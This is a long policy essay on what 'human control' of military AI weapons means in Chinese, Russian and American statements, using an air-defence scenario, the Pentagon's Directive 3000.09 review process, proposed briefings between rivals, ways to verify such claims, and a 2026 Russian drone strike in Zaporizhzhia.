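In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. China urged countries, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time.

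As written, China's standard is stricter than the American one because it mentions control, a term the United States avoids, and requires an off switch. But China did not specify who must exercise that control, or at what point between detecting a target and hitting it.

A second Chinese paper, from July 2022, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

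- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable, which is the usual reading, hardly any army would want to build one. A commander has no use for a weapon that cannot be stopped and doesn't distinguish between enemies and his own troops. A drone that chose and attacked targets by itself would fall outside the definition as long as someone could recall it. Under the same paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, provided they stay under human control and comply with the laws of war. Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its definition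 explains why it could do so with little effect on its own programmes.

The newer Chinese texts have not filled the gap. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control gave only general principles. That month China abstained on the resolution that the United States and Russia opposed. In February 2026 China and the United States declined to sign the declaration from an international summit on responsible military AI in Spain.

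China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so foreigners know less about the People's Liberation Army's rules than about the Pentagon's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told the US government broadcaster VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. That aim conflicts with close human control, because human approval takes time.

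### Russia leaves the method to each state

In 2023 Russia gave the same treaty group its defence ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The concept accepts human control as a principle. In its papers for the United Nations, Russia explains what it means by human control and is open about how little this requires.

According to these papers, a weapon's controls should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change what it is doing or switch it off. The mention of a control system seems to permit one machine to supervise another. Russia also holds that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control, and that this need not be done directly. A state might instead make the weapon more reliable, or limit its targets, where it operates and for how long. On this view, an army can control a weapon by setting limits in advance, even if nobody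 watches it afterwards.

Russian diplomats have also objected that the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments and campaigners use, politicises the discussion. Russia sees no need for a new treaty and has voted against each of the United Nations resolutions. Its official position hardly changed in 2025 and 2026, even as it deployed new weapons. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence considers one of them, the V2U attack drone, autonomous. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find and strike targets after losing its radio link. If the Ukrainians are right, the drone would still meet Russia's stated principle as long as someone had restricted where and what it could attack.

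### What the leaders agreed, and who wrote it down

The firmest joint statement is also the narrowest, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American official, urged China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment that only people would make that decision. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over it, but Russia was not part of their statement.

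The sentence covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend a response without contradicting it. The 2022 American nuclear policy review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Presumably China was not ready to accept those extra words, though neither government has explained the difference.

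Trump and Xi have since discussed AI at two summits, and the governments' accounts of those meetings fit together less well.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written: both leaders affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written: the same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | Written: a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written: an "AI Dialogue", the same channel, and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication |
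| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Written: Xi calls for AI that "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions |

In September the US and Chinese governments differed mostly over what to call AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers to "AI". The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. None of its eight items mentions human control. Xi raised the subject during the visit, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but as his own view.

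The Shenzhen understanding is more important and much less certain. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the presidents met. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. When Bessent spoke, the United States had not yet published an account of the meeting (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference, but the White House did not answer a newspaper's request for more detail (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

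The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and to keep AI under human control. His remark is about AI in general. Bessent might have been describing a separate exchange about weapons, or he might have given Xi's remark a military meaning. Either way, China has not publicly promised what Bessent described, and a Chinese official could later deny the promise without contradicting a published text, which would be harder with the Lima statement.

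Bessent himself gave more than one version. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length, and his sentences lead to different rules:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". This is the broadest version, and it would cover a single shot by a single gun.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This permits autonomy in minor ones.
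- "No major military operation" should start without a human. A general who orders an offensive satisfies this, whatever his drones do on their own over the following week.

He may have been speaking loosely on television. But his remarks are the only public record of the terms, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which version, if any, the presidents accepted. As TechRadar points out in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much a person has to do.

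### Four jobs that all count as human control

"Human control" can mean at least four different roles. An operator who decides picks the target herself, and the machine at most helps her hit it. An operator who approves lets the machine propose a target, but it cannot fire until she agrees. An operator who supervises lets the machine fire by itself unless she stops it. An operator who can only abort switches the system on and can switch it off, but does not monitor individual targets.

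Specialists call the first two arrangements "human in the loop" and the third "human on the loop". Some would also call the fourth "on the loop", while others would call it "out of the loop".

An army can use the same weapon under more than one of these arrangements. Just Security cites the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. An army using such a drone could drop that requirement by changing its orders or a software setting, and the aircraft would look the same to a foreign analyst.

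Approval also varies in strength, because a person can approve a group of targets at once. The American directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific target group. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance flight spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. An officer approved an attack on the formation, which no longer exists, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one at a time.

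### An air-defence battery under mass attack

These differences matter soonest in air defence, because the attacker sets the pace. Suppose a battery protects an air base near a border, and 80 objects come within its range over four minutes. Nearly all are attack drones, but one is a neighbour's patrol aircraft that has strayed off course. The battery has plenty of missiles. Its one officer needs 20 seconds to find and choose a target unaided, or 10 seconds to check one that the computer proposes. These numbers are invented but not extreme for a mass drone attack.

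| The officer's job | Objects the battery can fire at | Objects the officer can check individually |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on each target | 12 | 12 |
| Approves each target | 24 | 24 |
| Approves everything that fits a description | 80 | 0 |
| Supervises and can veto | 80 | 24 |
| Can only shut the battery down | 80 | 0 |

If the officer must approve each target, the battery never fires at 56 of the 80 objects. Few commanders would keep that rule while drones were hitting their aircraft. If she only supervises, the battery can fire at everything, but it receives a new object every three seconds and she needs ten to check one. If she checks objects in no particular order, the patrol aircraft has at best a 30% chance of being properly checked before the battery fires.

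Group approval is the most deceptive case. Before the attack, the officer might authorise the battery to shoot at anything flying low and slowly towards the base for the next ten minutes. Her government could then truthfully report that she had, in a sense, approved every shot, even though nobody had looked at the patrol aircraft, which was also flying low and slowly.

The number of officers also matters. Four officers dividing the work could check all 80 objects in 200 seconds, so the battery could keep the strictest form of approval and still fire at everything. Three would need 267 seconds, which is too long. Two armies with the same written rule could therefore behave quite differently if one puts more officers in the control cabin.

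Suppose the battery shoots down the patrol aircraft. A neighbour that believes an officer approves every target will suspect a deliberate attack, but one that knows batteries switch to supervised firing during mass attacks will think an error more likely. Both arrangements are consistent with the statement that humans control the weapon, but knowing which one was in use could change whether the neighbour retaliates.

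An officer's approval does not always prevent such errors. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and British investigators found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The soldiers were in the loop, but they had little information beyond the system's output.

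The official texts would probably permit every arrangement in the table except, perhaps, the last. Directive 3000.09 specifically allows supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one target at a time, and it exempts them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. China's unacceptable category would not include the battery, since an officer can switch it off and it fires only at certain kinds of object. Russia could point to the limits on area and target. Bessent's second and third versions might not apply at all, because shooting down drones is arguably not a major military action.

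The Pentagon official's assurance in June is harder to reconcile with the example, because a battery that fires unless someone vetoes selects its own targets. The official may not have counted the software in air-defence systems as AI, since some of it is decades old. If so, a listener would need to know what the Pentagon counts as AI before relying on the assurance.

### Would a shared definition solve it?

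One remedy is for the governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", as the researcher Jiang has called for. Liao made a similar argument to VOA, saying that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

The present vocabulary is inadequate, but the three governments would find it difficult to agree on a definition, since the Americans prefer "judgment" to "control" and the Russians object to the whole phrase. An agreed definition also might not settle much. A definition general enough to cover a submarine, a drone swarm and an air-defence battery would have to contain a word like "appropriate" or "sufficient", and the states could still disagree about what that word means.

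It may be easier to have each state explain how its forces would handle the same hypothetical situation, since the three would not have to agree on any terms. The delegations could receive the battery example a month ahead, with the same 80 objects and stray aircraft, and each could describe who does what. Their answers could be compared directly, which is seldom possible with general statements of principle, and a vague answer would be easy to notice next to a specific one.

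### Questions that a published principle leaves open

Whatever the format, a briefing would be worth holding only if it went beyond the published texts. It could do so by answering questions such as these:

- Which actions are important enough to require a person, and does shooting down one aircraft qualify?
- Does the person approve single targets or groups? If groups, when does the approval expire, and what happens when a group splits up?
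- How many targets may one operator be responsible for at the same time?
- Who can switch a system from approval to supervision, and does that officer have to report it?
- What does a weapon do when it loses contact with its operator? It might wait, return, or carry on attacking.
- Does the rule cover software that only recommends targets or warns of an attack?
- Which document is in force now, and what has changed since the last briefing?

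The last question matters for a country that requires itself to review its main directive every year. The question about lost contact is perhaps the most promising, since neither side wants a collision.

Some questions would also be easier to answer truthfully than others. A briefer may not know how a system behaves when dozens of targets appear together, and admitting this would be useful to the listeners. A briefer who claims that an officer carefully considers every target, even under the heaviest attack, should expect the listeners to calculate how much time the officer would have for each one.

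### The case for staying vague

Governments have deliberately left these questions open. One reason, which the United States gave in 2016, is that the right level of human judgment depends on circumstances, so a fixed rule would be wrong in some situations. A ship's crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile cannot work the same way as a staff with a day to plan an air raid.

Another reason is tactical. If an enemy learns that one officer approves each target and needs ten seconds to do it, it will send drones more often than every ten seconds. A government may also want to keep its options open. The April targeting doctrine allows for completely autonomous systems in future, so the Pentagon would not want to have promised Beijing that it won't use them.

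Trump has objected to openness more generally. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about the technology, not rules for using it. Bessent separated the two in November, insisting that keeping humans involved in major operations had nothing to do with competition. A state can tell a rival who must approve a strike without revealing how its software finds the target.

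The argument from circumstances is the weaker one. A single rule for all weapons would be foolish, but a government could still give several rules and explain when each applies. Armies already do this for their own soldiers, who otherwise could not know what they were allowed to do. A briefing could describe the usual arrangement for a few kinds of weapon and the conditions under which it changes.

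The tactical argument is much stronger, and no briefing will overcome it for rules that apply during a battle. No government will disclose how many seconds its officers have to decide or how many objects overwhelm them. But most of the misreadings a briefing could prevent happen before a war, when a patrol aircraft strays or a drone loses its signal and each side wonders what the other meant. A state could disclose that its batteries fire only after an officer approves each target, unless an attack is already under way, and that only a commander of a certain rank can declare that one is. An enemy planning to send 80 drones would learn little from this that it had not already assumed, while a neighbour whose patrol aircraft was lost would have some reason to expect a radio call before being fired on.

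Vagueness also worsens the security dilemma, which its defenders tend not to mention. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine cites "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as a reason American forces may need completely autonomous systems. If Chinese planners are writing something similar about the Americans, each government is preparing to give up human approval partly because it doubts the other will keep it.

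## Describing how AI weapons are approved

A government can promise human control of its weapons without naming an office or a test. To describe its approval process, it has to say which systems need approval, who signs off, what evidence those people see and when they may skip the procedure. Listeners can check each of those details later, and an invented process would have to fit everything else they know about the defense ministry.

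If a briefer says that a deputy minister approves every autonomous weapon, foreign analysts can look for that post in budgets and officials' biographies, or ask another officer about it a year later. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival's account has a 40% chance of being true. Honest briefers make mistakes, so the analyst assumes that each detail of a true account has a 95% chance of passing a check, and each detail of an invented one has an 80% chance.

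| Details checked | Result | Belief that the account is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It passes | 0.44 |
| 5 | All pass | 0.61 |
| 10 | All pass | 0.79 |
| 5 | One fails | 0.25 |

These figures overstate how well the method works because they treat the checks as independent, and a careful liar would make the details agree with one another. He could also copy another country's published procedure and fill in his own country's offices. Detail is risky for honest states too, since a true account with five details has nearly a one in four chance of failing at least one check.

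The exceptions are probably the most credible part of a state's account of how it approves AI weapons, because listing the weapons it exempts from review is an admission.

The United States evidently thinks a rival's rules are worth knowing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI technology and uses, and to foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

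### The American directive in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is a detailed public example of an approval procedure. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

The latest publicly known edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is from 2023. Trump's order set a deadline for a new edition, but three months after it, in early December, the defence press did not appear to have reported one. The Pentagon may have issued it quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, so an American briefer would have to start by saying whether the 2023 edition still applies. Some of the current rules may also be secret, because the order called for a classified annex by the same deadline.

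The Pentagon offices that deal with autonomous weapons are changing as well. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should reach its first operational stage by October 2027. A Pentagon office for unmanned systems will also try a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The 2023 directive requires realistic testing however a weapon is bought. A listener should ask whether the new process will keep that requirement and the same signatures.

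### Following one weapon through the process

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over 50 square kilometres for two hours and attacks any air-defence radar it finds. The drone would be autonomous under the directive and need senior review, because it would choose its own targets. This is true even if the operator tells it to look for a certain model of radar, since the directive considers a type of target too general to count as an operator's selection.

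A version that attacked only radars the operator had picked would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. If the Army built one drone that could work either way, the review would apply.

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior American officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment as the third official. The directive requires all three approvals each time, so any one of these officials can apparently stop the drone.

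The working group includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and staff officers. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official working on emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior leaders would still make the decision.

The evidence has to be stronger at the second review:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
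|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated that they can |
| Failures and tampering | The design makes both less likely and less harmful | The protections are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause a failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
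| Operators | No separate requirement | They have adequate training and can easily understand how to switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. They check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the radar drone cannot do that, it has to break off the attack or get input from its operator.

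A rival learns from this who decides how much error is acceptable, but not how reliable the drone must be. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no figure. The three officials might approve a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 50 flights, or they might insist on no more than once in 5,000.

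A variant of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Outsiders can't tell how large a software update must be to count as substantial.

The directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Without a two-minute explanation of this definition, Chinese officers who saw the radar drone at an American exercise before its second approval might think the Pentagon had broken its own rule.

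### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and other platforms with people on board, against very fast or very large attacks.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
- Weapons that affect equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it.

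The two kinds of supervised weapon may target only equipment, and a rival might ask whether an aircraft with a crew counts as equipment. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's procurement rules should make each programme record why the exemption applies. A commander needs specific approval to use one of these weapons outside the exemption.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Bondar and Mande argue that people wrongly apply the directive only to the drone or missile, when it should also cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. They read the existing definition as already supporting this, because it depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.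 But a briefing limited to the directive would still include little about early-warning and decision-support software, where a misunderstanding could be at least as dangerous.

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its checklist. Separate paragraphs of the directive still require testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't define urgency or specify when a waiver expires.

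Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in the defence act for 2026, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A foreign government would not necessarily see any notification. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the review applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders can therefore study the procedure in detail without knowing which weapons have been through it.

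### Legal reviews in Britain, China and Russia

Many other countries have a narrower duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews. In 2019 the United States, China and Russia all accepted guiding principles on autonomous weapons that repeat the duty to review them, which makes legal review a convenient subject for a first briefing.

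Article 36 doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what evidence they need, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result. These omissions matter more for autonomous weapons than for older ones. A lawyer can judge a new rifle largely from its specifications, but needs test results for the radar drone, because its ability to distinguish a radar from a civilian lorry depends on its software and on where the army uses it. Few test results exist before development, so it makes sense that the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons in two stages.

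Britain is a party to the Protocol and has published a description of how it reviews weapons. In November 2024 its defence ministry published a rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, which requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for using AI properly. The rulebook applies to AI across defence, including software that is not part of any weapon, so a briefing based on the British rules could cover decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

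China and Russia are also parties to the Protocol, so unlike the United States, they have a treaty duty to conduct Article 36 reviews. Their main published positions on military AI don't specify which office may reject an autonomous weapon or what evidence that office must see. Even a short briefing from either country would be useful if it gave the title of the official who signs the approval or an example of a weapon that failed its review.

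### A 20-minute briefing

An American briefer could cover the whole process in about 20 minutes, and Chinese and Russian briefers could follow the same outline.

| Minutes | What the briefer explains | What the briefer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Which edition of the rules is in force, and what has changed since the last briefing | The contents of any classified annex |
| 2–6 | Which weapons need senior review and which are exempt, with an example of each | The list of weapons under review |
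| 6–9 | Which officials sign at each stage, and what happens if one refuses | Their internal disagreements |
| 9–14 | What evidence they need, using an imaginary radar-hunting drone | Test scores, acceptable error rates and the countermeasures used in tests |
| 14–17 | Who can waive the review and for how long, and how many waivers they granted last year | Which weapons received waivers, and where they are |
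| 17–20 | How the armed forces monitor a weapon in service, and who investigates an accident | Software, sensor data and faults that engineers have not yet fixed |

The number of waivers would probably be the most valuable figure in the briefing and the hardest to get approval to share. If it jumped from none to a dozen, a rival might conclude that the United States was preparing for war. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by sharing the figure a year late.

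The briefer should leave a written copy with the main terms translated, so that listeners can compare it with the next year's. Questions should get at least as much time as the talk. A listener might ask whether anyone has ever refused to sign, or how the officials would treat a software update sent to the drone during a crisis.

### What detail costs

Procedural detail can help an opponent in several ways, first by revealing how quickly weapons can be approved. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on faster approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester has to tell Hegseth's office. Officials will grant interim approvals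 when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

An opponent designing a new attack drone could use those deadlines to estimate how soon American units might field a response. It would also know that some equipment enters service before the paperwork is complete. But the deadlines are in days and weeks, and an enemy could not learn from them how many seconds an operator has to fire. The Pentagon publicised the memo, so it presumably considered the disclosure harmless.

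The memo also shows how quickly a detailed briefing can go out of date. Hegseth had issued a replacement by 10 November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). An officer who had described the first version to Chinese counterparts in October might have needed to correct himself a few weeks later. If he had not, they could have taken an honest mistake for a lie.

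Thresholds are more sensitive than deadlines. If an opponent knew exactly how large a software change must be to require new reviews, it might introduce a decoy that the radar drone could defeat only with a change of that size. The American fix would then need six approvals, three at each stage, or a waiver. A briefer can avoid most of this danger by stating the rule without disclosing the Pentagon's threshold.

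An opponent could also look for weak points among the exemptions. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had studied attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons. According to his office, Gallego was concerned that adversaries could use such accidents to undermine American basing and overflight rights. An adversary with that aim might well start with the supervised weapons that guard bases abroad, because they do not need senior review. But this exemption is already in the published directive, so a briefing would add little to the risk.

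Listeners, by contrast, risk relying on an approval process that the briefing country later waives. A rival that expects six approvals before the United States fields a new weapon could be surprised in the first week of a war. The briefing should therefore explain how the process can be waived as carefully as it explains the process itself.

Even in peacetime, officials do not always follow written guidance closely. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps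 staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

The principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the reviews under Directive 3000.09, so the survey does not show that any weapon skipped a senior review. It does show how an accurate briefing could still mislead, since a general could describe the monitoring policy correctly without mentioning that the office responsible for it is mostly empty. Rivals might not always be able to discover such a gap, but American auditors disclosed this one.

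### What Washington has already given away

The Pentagon cleared the whole 2023 directive, including the flowchart, for public release. A briefer who read it aloud to Chinese officers would reveal no secrets, so the security objection applies only to what the briefer adds.

This also leaves Washington with less to trade, because Beijing can download the American procedure whether or not it describes its own. If the United States offered to explain the published text in return for a Chinese account, Beijing would be giving up new information for material it already has. It could reasonably refuse, or send an officer to listen and say nothing.

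The United States could still share its April targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but unpublished. NDTV reports that the only public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon could also explain how it applies the directive to realistic cases.

The directive is being rewritten, and the Pentagon would probably lose more than it gained by keeping the new edition unpublished, even though doing so would again give it something to exchange. American allies, legislators and soldiers also need to know the rules, and Gallego had to ask whether allied governments had been briefed on the autonomous weapons in use. Publication also makes the American account more believable, because journalists and congressional auditors can contradict it. If only Chinese officers had seen a rule, the Pentagon could change it without anyone at home noticing.

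Washington would do better to publish the new directive and explain it only in exchange for comparable information from China. Chinese officers can read the rule online, but they would have to attend the briefing to learn how many waivers the Pentagon granted or how it would handle the radar drone.

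## Checking an AI briefing against behaviour

American analysts could test the Soviet claim of a defensive doctrine by counting the tanks that left Eastern Europe. Counting a rival's attack drones would not show whether an officer approves each target, because the same drone can fly with or without that approval. Engineers can also remove the approval requirement from a whole fleet overnight with a software update.

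The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, since the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but the methods are not mature enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive. Even with better methods, an inspector would need to know that the software she examined was still the software running days later.

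*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), an article for the American security site Lawfare, concludes that "it's easier to lie if the technology provides scant evidence of planned wrongdoing". The main reason it gives is that knowing a state owns a general-purpose AI model isn't enough to predict how the state will use it, since an army can use the same model to summarise reports or to select targets. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) adds that such models make it cheap to adapt civilian AI for military use, which makes a state's intentions harder to discern.

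Shoker and colleagues also say that lying is even easier when there are no agreed rules for calling out a breach. This part of their argument favours briefings, because a rival can quote a recorded statement back to the state that made it.

Decision-support software is the hardest case because it has no distinctive hardware. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns that even the officers using it have difficulty verifying its recommendations independently. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, refers to reports that US forces used the language model Claude in the Iran war through a system called Maven. Outsiders learned of this from the press, and a satellite would not have revealed it.

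### What outsiders can still observe

Suppose a general tells his rivals that an officer approves each target before any of his drones attacks. This claim is much more specific than a promise of human control, and several kinds of evidence could count against it. As in the earlier Bayesian example, each kind is useful only to the extent that it would differ between an honest army and a lying one. The ratings here are rough judgements.

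| Evidence | What would count against the claim | How a lying army could avoid it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Drones strike faster than the officers present could approve | Slow down when foreigners are watching | Fair |
| Operator training | Crews learn to launch drones and leave | Teach approval openly and the other method in secret | Fair |
| Communications links | Drones have no way to reach an operator | Fit a link and ignore it | Good for exposing a lie, poor for confirming the truth |
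| Staffing | Too few operators for the number of drones | Post extra operators in peacetime | Fair |
| Procurement documents | A contract asks for drones that choose targets alone | Classify the contract | Fair in open countries, poor elsewhere |
| Budgets | Money moves from crews to autonomy | Hide small sums in large programmes | Poor |
| Battlefield conduct | Wreckage or radio records point to attacks without an operator | Encrypt the software | Good, but available only after fighting starts |
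| Incident explanations | The explanation conflicts with the briefing | Blame every error on an officer | Poor, or fair if the state disclosed the flaw earlier |

Communications links give the clearest evidence, but only for disproving the general's claim that an officer approves each target. The officer has to see a target to approve it, so the drone must send back a picture and receive an answer. If it can do neither, the claim is false for that drone. An antenna proves much less. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, software can take over when jamming cuts the link, so a drone can fly both with and without an operator on the same mission. Radio silence is also inconclusive, because some drones receive their instructions through a fibre-optic cable.

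Staffing offers a similar check on a claim that an officer reviews every target. If 300 drones attack within ten minutes and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each target, the unit needs at least ten officers. An analyst who learns that it has only two can reject the claim. Finding ten would not confirm it, because they may be doing something else.

Exercises were better evidence in 1988 than they would be now. A foreign observer could hardly miss three weeks of Soviet troops practising defence. But an officer approves a drone's target by pressing a button, which an army can easily stage for visitors. Training is probably harder to fake because thousands of soldiers have to learn the real procedure, and some of them will talk about it. However, even an army that briefed honestly may teach its crews to fight without a link if it expects jamming.

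Outsiders can learn a fair amount from what a country buys and tests, if it publishes the information. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), for example, assesses American spending from outside the Pentagon. But the sums that matter most may be too small to notice. One computer that investigators found in Russian drones costs from $249, so fitting it to 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million. Its maker, Nvidia, does not sell it in Russia, but buyers there can find it on resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

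A state's explanation of an incident is weak evidence because the state has a strong interest in being believed. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error than after an error by an AI-directed system. Some would want to punish the rival for letting a machine decide. A government whose drone selected the wrong target therefore has a reason to blame an officer, especially if it has told its rivals that officers approve every strike. Rivals have more reason to believe a government that blames its software, because that admission is damaging.

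Shoker and colleagues suggest a way to make such an admission even more credible. If a state has already disclosed a weakness in a system and that weakness later causes an accident, its rivals have a reason to accept that the accident was a malfunction. For example, if a briefer mentions in March that a drone's navigation fails over snow, rivals have more reason to believe that a drone that crosses a border the following winter did so by mistake.

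Even an honest government may not know whom to blame for an incident. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the ship's Aegis system first misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew relied on the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than himself.

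### A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the drone's software then chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three civilians.

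The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Because the onboard computer was not encrypted, Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code specifying what it had been trained to attack. This evidence offers an unusually good opportunity to compare a state's declared policy with its conduct. Russia accepts human control as a principle, and its papers for the United Nations describe several ways to exercise it.

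| Russia's stated position | What investigators reported | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A state can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets | The software looked for particular kinds of object | Consistent |
| It can also limit where the weapon operates | Operators sent the drone towards one petrol station | Consistent |
| An operator or "upper-level control system" should be able to redirect the weapon or switch it off | The drone had no antenna for reaching an operator | Apparently inconsistent |

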